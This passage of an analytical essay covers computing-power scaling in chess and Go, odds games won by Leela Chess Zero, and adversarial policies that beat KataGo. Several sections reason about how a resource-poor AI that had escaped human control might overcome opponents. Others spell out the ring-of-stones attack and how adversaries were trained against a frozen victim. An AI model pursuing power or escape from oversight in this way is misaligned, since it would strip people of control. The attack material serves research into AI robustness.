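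On a small board, or near the end of a game, a program can make up for this by searching all the way to the finish. The problem probably extends beyond Nim. In an impartial game, both players have the same moves available in any position, and a theorem shows that every finite game of this kind is equivalent to Nim when the player who makes the last move wins. Zhou and Riis also describe chess positions in which Leela has trouble because the best move depends on something like parity.

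A person who knows the rule for winning Nim could beat the trained program from any winning position, so the difficulty of computing perfect play can't explain the program's failure. The program had enough computation to apply the rule, but its training gave it no way to discover the rule.

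## How much strength additional computing power buys

More computation did little for the Nim program, but it has usually made chess and Go programs stronger. A chess machine a thousand times faster than its rival searches about four half-moves deeper. Deep Blue's builders, planning the hardware to beat Kasparov, expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points. At that rate, a thousandfold increase adds 600 points, giving the faster machine an expected score of 0.97 per game.

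### Sixty years of chess and Go programs

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared that estimate with the historical record, using 31 data points on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 on Go programs since 1990. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Chess programs used about 38% more computing power each year and gained about 38 points a year, so exponential growth in computing power gave roughly linear growth in rating.

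Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in the chess ratings and 49% in Go. These figures probably overstate the effect of hardware, because algorithms improved over the same decades and a straight line through the data can't separate the two. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. They defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' experiments in which more computation improves the same program. Those experiments show that computation has a real effect, but they don't confirm the estimate of 242 points.

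Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern outside games. In US weather forecasting, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. They conclude that progress in many fields will become very expensive if computing stops getting cheaper.

### Experiments with small games

Experiments avoid much of the problem with historical data, because a researcher can hold the method fixed and change only the computation. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. An existing program plays perfectly on all these boards, so he could measure how far each network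 was from perfect play.

With little training computation, the networks played no better than at random. Above a certain amount, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, until it levelled off at perfect play. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so going from a 3 × 3 board to a 9 × 9 board multiplied it by about 118,000. The number of ways to arrange black pieces, white pieces and empty cells on the board grows from about 20,000 to 4 × 10^38 over the same range. The computation needed therefore grew exponentially with the width of the board, as a complexity theorist might expect, but far more slowly than the number of arrangements.

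Jones also varied how much the networks searched during play. On the 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, for example by searching 10 positions per move instead of 150. Because a program trains once but searches at every move, extra training saves computation overall if the program will play many games.

Jones notes that in the steep part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's computation wins roughly two thirds of the time. He compares this to a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), this kind of independent guessing gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation. Training in Hex gained somewhat more, and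 the chess and Go programs gained much less. One possible reason is that the toy player can always identify its highest number, but a chess program can't always identify the best of the moves it considers.

Later experiments found the same kind of line with different slopes. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. In both games, the programs gained about 220 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, again until they approached perfect play. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the same kind of line to tasks with no opponent, rating the trained agents by simulating contests between them.

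However, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that ratings in checkers and in Oware, a game much like Awari, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The programs had not reached perfect play, since Oware programs trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play converge on a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions recur often in training. The largest networks became more accurate on these positions and less accurate on the early ones, which matter more for winning.

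### Felten's inference from the chess curve

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, used the chess record to question the idea of an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, Felten showed that computer chess ratings had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithms both improved exponentially. He then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess.

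In that case, a machine's performance as a designer would grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to that performance, it reaches about *T* log *T* after time *T*. Between *T* = 100 and *T* = 1,000 it would increase 15-fold, compared with 10-fold for a straight line and an astronomical factor for most exponentials. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know it, and he argued that people who predict an explosion need to show otherwise.

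Felten called Elo rating "the natural measure" of chess skill. But Elo ratings are logarithmic by definition, so a straight line on his chart represents exponential growth on another scale. If player A is rated *D* points above player B, A's expected score divided by B's is 10^(*D*/400). Without draws, this ratio is A's odds of winning.

Now suppose that each doubling of computation adds *g* points, and that A has *r* times as much computation as B. A is then ahead by log₂ *r* doublings, so *D* = *g* × log₂ *r*. Substituting this into the ratio gives

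odds = 10^(*g* × log₂ *r* / 400) ≈ *r*^(*g*/120).

A steady gain in rating per doubling is therefore a power law in the odds. With *g* = 60, the exponent is a half, so a hundredfold advantage in computation gives odds of about ten to one:

| Computation compared with opponent | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
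| 100 times | 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 times | 600 | 32 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 times | 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |

All three measures describe the same games, but the last tenfold increase in computing power looks much smaller by expected score than by the other two. It added only 0.02 points per game, yet it raised the rating as much as the first tenfold increase did and tripled an already large advantage in odds.

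The exponent is about 0.6 for the historical chess and Go data, 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago, and 1.25 for Hex. A hundredfold advantage in computation would therefore give odds of winning of about 16 to 1 in chess, 13 to 1 in Connect Four and over 300 to 1 in Hex. The Hex figure applies only where there is room to improve, because no amount of computation helps against an opponent who plays perfectly.

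Linear growth in rating can also be much less reassuring than it looks on Felten's chart, because yearly gains add up to a large lead. If a program equals the world champion and then gains 38 points a year, after 20 years it is 760 points ahead of a champion as strong as the first. Its expected score against that champion is almost 0.99 per game. So the chess record is no evidence that exponential growth in inputs gives programs only a modest advantage over people.

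But Felten was asking about the speed of self-improvement, and his answer also depends on the scale. If a machine's performance as a designer follows the odds instead of the rating, its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level raised to the power *α*, the exponent from above. With the chess value of 0.6, intelligence grows roughly as *T*^2.5, which is faster than *T* log *T* but is not an explosion. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth. With the Hex value of 1.25, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. In practice, growth would accelerate until something outside the formula stopped it.

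The game data don't show which scale is right for designing machines. The odds scale isn't obviously better than Felten's, since a designer who beats a rival ten times out of eleven doesn't necessarily work ten times as fast. Applying either model would require measuring how research output depends on the researcher's ability. Felten is therefore right to doubt "unquestionably", but the chess curve gives little reason to expect slow growth instead.

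The choice of scale also matters for competition between AI developers. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer whose spending on computation grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, when both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, but that on a measure without a maximum, it closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation.

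Elo ratings rise faster than that. If both developers built chess programs, each program would eventually score nearly 100% against Magnus Carlsen, and the difference in their budgets would hardly affect the results. In games between the two programs, the richer developer's lead would keep growing as long as there was room to improve. A power-seeking AI could face either situation. Extra computation may help it little in persuading someone who is easy to persuade, but a lot in outbidding a similar system.

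### Small advantages over a match

Gwern's estimate that Komodo would have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match against Carlsen assumes that no game ends in a draw. Allowing for draws strengthens Gwern's conclusion. At the other extreme, if Komodo never lost, it would reach its expected score of 0.94 by winning 88% of its games and drawing 12%. It would then fail to win the match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches instead of once in 500.

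With a small advantage the correction is more complicated. Draws dominate chess at the top level, while Go normally has none, as *Search-contempt* (2025) points out. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6 in its long match with Stockfish, for an average score of about 0.57. The following figures assume that each game is independent and has those same chances:

| Length of match | AlphaZero wins | Match tied | AlphaZero loses |
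|---|---|---|---|
| 5 games | 56% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 5 games, same average score but no draws | 64% | none | 36% |
| 100 games | 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 100 games, same average score but no draws | 92% | 3% | 5% |

In a short match, draws often prevent the better player from winning, but they protect it even more from losing. In a long match, draws make the result more certain because they reduce how much the total score varies by chance. A lead of about 52 points barely helps predict who will win one game, but it nearly guarantees victory over a hundred games.

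The reason is that a player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. A player with a tenth of the advantage therefore needs about a hundred times as many games to be equally likely to finish ahead. This holds only if luck in one game is independent of luck in the next. If the weaker player discovers a winning line that the stronger one can't learn to avoid, more games give the weaker player more chances to repeat it. Playing more games also doesn't help the stronger player if the weaker one can always draw, as a careful child can at noughts and crosses.

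Advantages can compound when the winner of one round starts the next with more. Gwern's examples include investment, where an edge of 1% a year can be worth a fortune, although an investor who reinvests everything and grows 1% faster than a rival each year will take about 70 years to double their wealth relative to the rival's. Advantages don't compound between chess games, because both players start each game with 16 pieces. Outside games the effect can be much stronger, but a single unrecoverable loss can end it. Small advantages are also less useful in a contest that happens only once, unless it has many steps over which they can add up.

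### What search adds to a trained network

A program can use computation before a game, for training, or during it, for search. Removing the search from a trained program shows how much of its strength comes from looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it did no search and played the move to which its network gave the highest probability. By the Elo formula, that difference corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, though such a figure is too large to check by direct play.

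Even without search, the network was only 89 Elo points below the version of AlphaGo that had used search to beat the European champion 5–0.

Chess programs also gain a lot from search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with 400 simulations per move and with none. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) did the same for a small program that learned from scratch in two and a half days on an eight-chip machine.

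| Program | Network alone | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 5 seconds per move | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero in chess, 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| 2026 chess program, 100,000 searches | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings are on the same scale. Ruoss and colleagues also had these two programs choose moves by using their value networks to evaluate the position after each legal move. This raised AlphaZero's rating to 1,992 and Leela's to 2,418, so even looking just one move ahead recovered part of the lost strength.

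The main experiment in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" was to build a strong chess player that doesn't search. Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, spending a twentieth of a second on each move and producing 15.3 billion evaluations. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, then learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation from the position and the move. During play, it estimates the value of each legal move and picks the highest, without working out what the opponent might do next.

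The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. That is grandmaster level on Lichess, but the site's ratings aren't comparable with official ones such as Carlsen's 2882. Memorization can't explain this result, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, nearly the same as AlphaZero with its 400 simulations.

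Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the human and computer ratings may not be comparable, and that programs are better at exploiting its occasional tactical mistakes. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because when several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans without completing any. The researchers therefore used search, but only in positions that were already won. Stockfish chose among the top five moves if all of them appeared more than 99% likely to win and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

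The network also depended on search for its training. Producing its training evaluations with Stockfish took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor, and AlphaGo Zero's network likewise learned from the results of millions of searches. In both cases, much of the planning took place before the game began. A network can store the results of this planning in a form it can apply to new positions, as Jones's trade-off between training and search would suggest.

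In a tournament among the programs, the network still finished 412 rating points behind the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate, which gives it an expected score of about 0.09 per game against that version. Increasing the network's size from 9 million to 136 million adjustable numbers had added 234 points, and doubling the larger size added another 40. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap or whether a different design is needed.

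## How large a handicap better play can overcome

Ordinary matches give both sides equal forces, but an AI seeking power would probably start with far less than its opponents, since governments and companies already control most of the world's money, factories and weapons. Chess players have long made games between players of unequal skill interesting by giving odds, which means the stronger player removes some of their own pieces before the game. At knight odds, for example, the stronger player starts without one knight.

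### Arguments from unequal games

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines playing chess against a machine a hundred times smarter than a person. If the machine has only its king and pawns, even a casual player will beat it by trading pieces. Hoel guesses that in StarCraft, a 30-second delay at the start would probably be enough for great human players to win consistently. He compares a lone superintelligence trying to conquer the world to a StarCraft player with one worker unit on a map already full of enemy bases.

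Hoel is surely right about the king and pawns, but he reports no test of the 30-second delay. His examples show that some positions are hopeless for any player, but not how large a handicap has to be to make a position hopeless.

In *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, Ted Sanders estimated how much losing a queen would weaken AlphaZero. He took AlphaZero's rating as 3500 and the value of a pawn as about 200 points. A queen is worth nine or ten pawns, so without its queen AlphaZero should play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. At that 1,000-point gap, AlphaZero's expected score would be about 0.003 per game.

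In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested in 2023 how large a handicap better play can overcome. He estimated his own rating at about 1100 and played Stockfish 14 at the strongest setting on Lichess, which gave the engine one second per move.

| Stockfish started without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Its queen | Lost 1 game in 10 |
| Both bishops | Won about half |
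| A rook | Lost about 20 games before his first draw, and needed about 30 more for his first win |
| A knight | Lost every game |

At queen odds, he tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), he began with 39 points of material to the engine's 30, or 30% more. If both sides trade off all their bishops and knights, he has 27 points to 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

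This was even worse for the engine than Sanders's arithmetic suggests, since a player rated 1500 should score about 0.91 against one rated 1100. titotal concluded that there is always some shortage of resources that intelligence can't overcome. But Stockfish's developers built it to win from equal positions against other engines, so the experiment may have underestimated how well a program could play without a queen.

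### What engines trained for odds did

The Leela Chess Zero project has since built versions of its engine for odds games. The table shows their main results against strong players. "3+2" means that the human had three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Opponent | Leela started without | Time | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | 3+2 | 1, 1, 4 | 25% |
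| Aleksandr Lenderman, autumn 2024 | A knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | 3+2 | 6, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Awonder Liang, same match | A knight | Other time limits | 0, 3, 1 | 38% |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | A knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | A rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
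| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | A rook | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Leela scored 25% in its 3+2 games against the grandmaster Navara and 80% in those of a later match against Liang, a grandmaster with an almost identical rating. The rules and the handicap were the same, but by the second match the developers had trained a network for odds games. Before Leela's unofficial match with Lenderman, which Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, the best result by an engine giving knight odds to grandmasters at that speed had been Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

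Benjamin, who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue for its rematch with Kasparov, played the project's first knight-odds match at a slow, classical time limit. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes the result from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers. Benjamin won narrowly, 4.5–3.5, winning the first two games and then losing one and drawing five.

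Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, did much worse. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, writes that Nakamura intended to play three games at knight odds but kept playing to try for a second win, which he didn't get. He scored 12.5%, compared with the 4% that other players in the world's top 50 had scored in 80 games. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura also lost a 14-game match at rook odds, even though he had the first move in eight of the games.

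Sanders's prediction failed at queen odds in bullet chess, where each player has about a minute for the whole game. Kaufman, posting in the same thread as Blass, reports that Leela, playing without its queen, won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against players rated above 3000 in bullet on Lichess, where ratings are well above official ones. But with one extra second per move, or a second minute on the clock, the best players could outscore Leela.

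Casual online results probably make the engine look somewhat too strong. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who keep winning lose interest, and that opponents play too fast because Leela does. The Jerusalem tournament is better evidence, because the players met in a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* puts the opponents' average rating at 2166 and Leela's performance rating without a rook at 2321. Many of the players were teenagers, who are often stronger than their ratings suggest, so Leela's true performance may have been higher.

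For a challenge in March 2026, Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games. In the first 300 games, at three minutes each or a similar speed, Leela scored over 86% against grandmasters and international masters (the title just below grandmaster). The organisers then allowed an extra second per move. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, rated above 2700 in official blitz (games of a few minutes per side), won the prize with a total score of 20–14. Nobody else made an even score at that speed.

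### How to play a lost position

In a lost position, the opponent has a winning reply to every move. Working backwards from the end of the game, as programs do in noughts and crosses, therefore scores every move −1 and gives no reason to choose one over another. An engine's evaluation function can still rank the moves, but only by how well they hold out against an opponent who plays as well as the engine.

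This can lead the engine to choose moves that lose easily. *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024) discusses a position in which Black can either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that requires a surprising sacrifice. Both moves lose against perfect play. Giving up the rook is almost like resigning, but even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate.

Suppose that 95% of opponents would win after the first move and 30% after the second, and that the rest would draw. The first move then has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the second has 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The engine needs a model of its opponent's likely mistakes to distinguish the two moves.

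Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt, which uses the rating difference between the players to adjust the search's estimates of the chances of a win, draw or loss (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). This gave reasonable play at knight odds. But when bishops were missing, the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still on the board (Leela Chess Zero, *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, 2024).

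The next improvement was to train networks on odds games. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (Kaufman) describes how the developers start from a strong existing network and generate 100,000 to 500,000 training games. In every game, one side starts with missing pieces and a network trained to imitate human players plays the other. The new network therefore learns how to play one colour with missing pieces and how people tend to reply with the other.

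The search also had to change. In AlphaZero's kind of search, the opponent's best replies gradually receive most of the tries. If a trap has only one good answer, it may look promising in a short search, but a long search finds the answer and evaluates the trap as if the opponent will play it. Searching for longer can therefore lead the engine to reject its best practical chances. A method called search contempt freezes the probabilities of the opponent's replies at some point and samples from them after that. A good answer with a probability of 10% at that point continues to receive about a tenth of the tries. Newer versions spend part of each search on ordinary analysis, so that the engine doesn't blunder while setting traps.

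Trades favor the side with more material, so Leela avoids them and titotal looked for them. Kaufman points out that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives an example in which Leela retreats a knight instead of exchanging it, although the retreat worsens its position. Leela also chooses pawn structures that few people have experience with. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish some of these moves. Kaufman thinks the odds programs would still handle missing pieces better than ordinary engines do when the opponent is an engine, but by a smaller margin than against people.

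The model of the opponent can also be wrong. Leela's search treats the opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so it often accepts an unnecessary early draw by repetition. In the thread on Nakamura's rook-odds match, an amateur who had played 14 games at the same odds and speed replied to Kaufman. He had lost nine and drawn five, the same number of draws as Nakamura. In two of the drawn games he posted, he kept the position closed and moved his king back and forth between two squares.

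### Time, skill and the size of the handicap

Thinking time makes a large difference. Liang scored 20% in his ten games at 3+2 and 62.5% in his other four. Four games is a small sample, but the player, the handicap and the engine were the same throughout. Leela Chess Zero's results at rook odds allow a broader comparison. In fast games against players in the world's top 50, mostly at 3+2, Leela's performance rating was 2909. In the slow games in Jerusalem, it was 2321, about 600 points lower. The quality of play usually differs by about 500 points between such fast and slow games, so extra time seems to be slightly more valuable when there is a handicap.

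The extra time helped only the human players, because Leela moved quickly in all of these matches. In Jerusalem it played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. After Benjamin's first three games, its operators raised its limit from 20,000 positions per move (about one second) to 30,000 (about a second and a half). Leela didn't lose another game in the match, though Kaufman said this could be a coincidence. An engine that used all its time might do better in slow games, but only if a longer search still exploited its opponent's likely mistakes.

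A handicap is worth more to a stronger player. Kaufman, in a passage that titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players soon lose a piece or two anyway, so an extra one seldom decides the game. In Jerusalem, every player who beat Leela scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with an engine's choices. Some players lost despite scoring 90–92%.

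A rook is a larger handicap than a knight, but not by much. Nakamura scored against Leela like a player rated about 340 points below it at knight odds and 130 below it at rook odds. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, Leela would break even against a player rated about 2600 at knight odds and 2400 at rook odds. Both comparisons put the difference at about 200 points, though Nakamura's extra games with White make his figures less comparable. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, by which time Leela may have won back some material.

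These figures also allow a fairer test of Sanders's rule. At 200 points per pawn, AlphaZero should play at about 2900 without a knight and 2500 without a rook. Both numbers are somewhat higher than the project's estimates for slow games, so the rule, if anything, overestimated the engine's strength there. But it greatly underestimated the engine's strength in fast games. It predicts a strength of about 1500 at queen odds, while according to Leela Chess Zero, a person now needs to be close to international master level to break even in blitz.

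titotal's result would probably be different now too. In December 2024, Leela Chess Zero put the rating of its queen-odds program at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. titotal's Lichess rating was 1600 in games of medium length. Even against the lower figure, his expected score would be only about 0.09, although a player who takes a long time over each move could do better than this suggests.

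### Handicap stones in Go

Handicaps are common in Go, where the weaker player places two or more extra stones on the board before the game starts. These handicaps have given top professionals a chance against strong programs. In January 2018, Ke Jie lost to the Chinese program Fine Art with a two-stone handicap. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played three games against the Korean program HanDol, winning one of the two in which he had a two-stone handicap and losing the one on equal terms. Three handicap games are very little evidence, and programs have become stronger since, but a commenter on *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* notes that people can still beat Go programs with a large enough handicap.

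### How small these handicaps are

Even the largest of these chess handicaps leaves the engine with most of its army:

| Leela starts without | Share of the opponent's material |
|---|---|
| A knight | 92% |
| A rook | 87% |
| A queen | 77% |
| Both bishops and both knights | 69% |

The last of these handicaps is too large even against near-beginners. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela at these odds after about ten attempts, which took 40 minutes altogether. Hoel's player with one worker unit against a full map starts with a far smaller share of the resources than Leela had in those games, as does a newly built AI that controls a few accounts and some rented computers.

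The percentages don't apply directly to other conflicts. titotal notes that generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered, so 30% more people would not equal an extra queen. A chess player also can't recruit the opponent's pieces or build up strength before the opponent notices. An AI outside a game might be able to do both, and some critics of Sanders argue that richer settings reward intelligence more for reasons like these.

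Practice may be harder to get outside games. Leela improved so quickly because it could play hundreds of thousands of training games, without risk, against networks that make human mistakes. An AI that was very short of resources would need a similarly good model of the people opposing it, and it could lose the few resources it had in failed attempts to learn about them.

titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control, with far more resources, might defeat a more intelligent one that had escaped. Kaufman's estimates give this some support, since they imply that extra material is worth most to a player who is already skilled. People who had the help of such an AI, and time to use it, would therefore be much harder to beat than the same people playing blitz.

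## Strategies that defeat superhuman programs

A weaker player can sometimes beat a superhuman program without a handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe a program that beats the Go program KataGo in nearly every game but loses to human novices. They call it an adversarial policy, or adversary, because it is only good at making one particular opponent play badly.

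### How the adversary learned

During a game, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Its advantage came from grey-box access in training, which meant it could run KataGo's network on any position, but without access to the network's weights. KataGo also stayed the same while the adversary trained.

KataGo had learned by self-play, but the adversary played about a million games against KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. In its search, a self-play program models its opponent as choosing moves the same way it does, while the adversary used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. Leela's odds networks similarly depend on a model of human mistakes.

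A new adversary network would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it started training against an early, weak version. Each time the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version. It finished against the strongest one, which by then was searching up to 131,072 positions per move.

The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, for 0.13% of the computation that KataGo's training had taken. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against passing too early, and this adversary lost every game. They trained a second one against the patched program, and it also beat the unpatched KataGo:

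| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The team estimates that KataGo is already stronger than any human when it searches a few hundred positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move, and searching more didn't help it. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and a version trained with about half of that was nearly as effective.

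On a public Go server, the adversary played over 2,300 games and ranked as a novice. A co-author who was new to Go also beat the adversary. So KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle, because they put all players in a single order.

### The ring of stones

In Go, stones never move once a player has placed them. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it.

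The second adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up into a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game because the ring is so large. In one game this took more than a hundred moves, and for most of that time KataGo could easily have saved its stones. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the right move. But KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the last move.

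David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network passes information from stone to stone along a group and, when the group forms a ring, doesn't detect that it has returned to the start. It would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but the shape clearly matters. When the researchers swapped a stone or two to break a ring, many versions of KataGo changed their evaluation dramatically, although the real state of the game had barely changed.

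A person can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a program his team had not built, the strongest then available on the Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their later work, calls the people who can win this way amateurs. Players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs, including Fine Art, which had beaten Ke Jie.

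### Attempts to close the gap

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. Five months later, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. But after further training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own, training new adversaries against each. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary with that used for the program it attacked.

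| Program attacked | Positions per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
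| Program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the adversaries in the table won with some form of the ring. People find these forms similar and equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Another adversary instead got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repetition stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but fewer when KataGo searched more deeply.

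In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries but was still vulnerable to new ones. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, so the defence gave some protection. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the final version lost 66% of ordinary games against the undefended KataGo of 2022.

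The transformer experiment tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. The other programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but the new program had the same weakness. This makes self-play training a more likely cause, although the transformer had much less training than KataGo and a larger one might do better.

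More search reduces KataGo's losing mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake after searching 1,600 positions. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary trained against deeper search learned to set longer traps, with an average of about eight moves between KataGo's mistake and the capture instead of six. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

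The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. No published test seems to show whether later versions have closed the gap.

### Ten wins in a row against OpenAI Five

The public test of OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program, shows what strategies people can find without access to a program's network. OpenAI let anyone play against it for four days in April 2019. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one program and wanted to find out how vulnerable the team version was to them.

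*OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (Engadget, 2019) reports that people won only 42 games. One team won ten of these, and three other teams each won three in a row, so four teams accounted for at least 19 of the 42 wins. GamesBeat reports that the first human win took 459 games.

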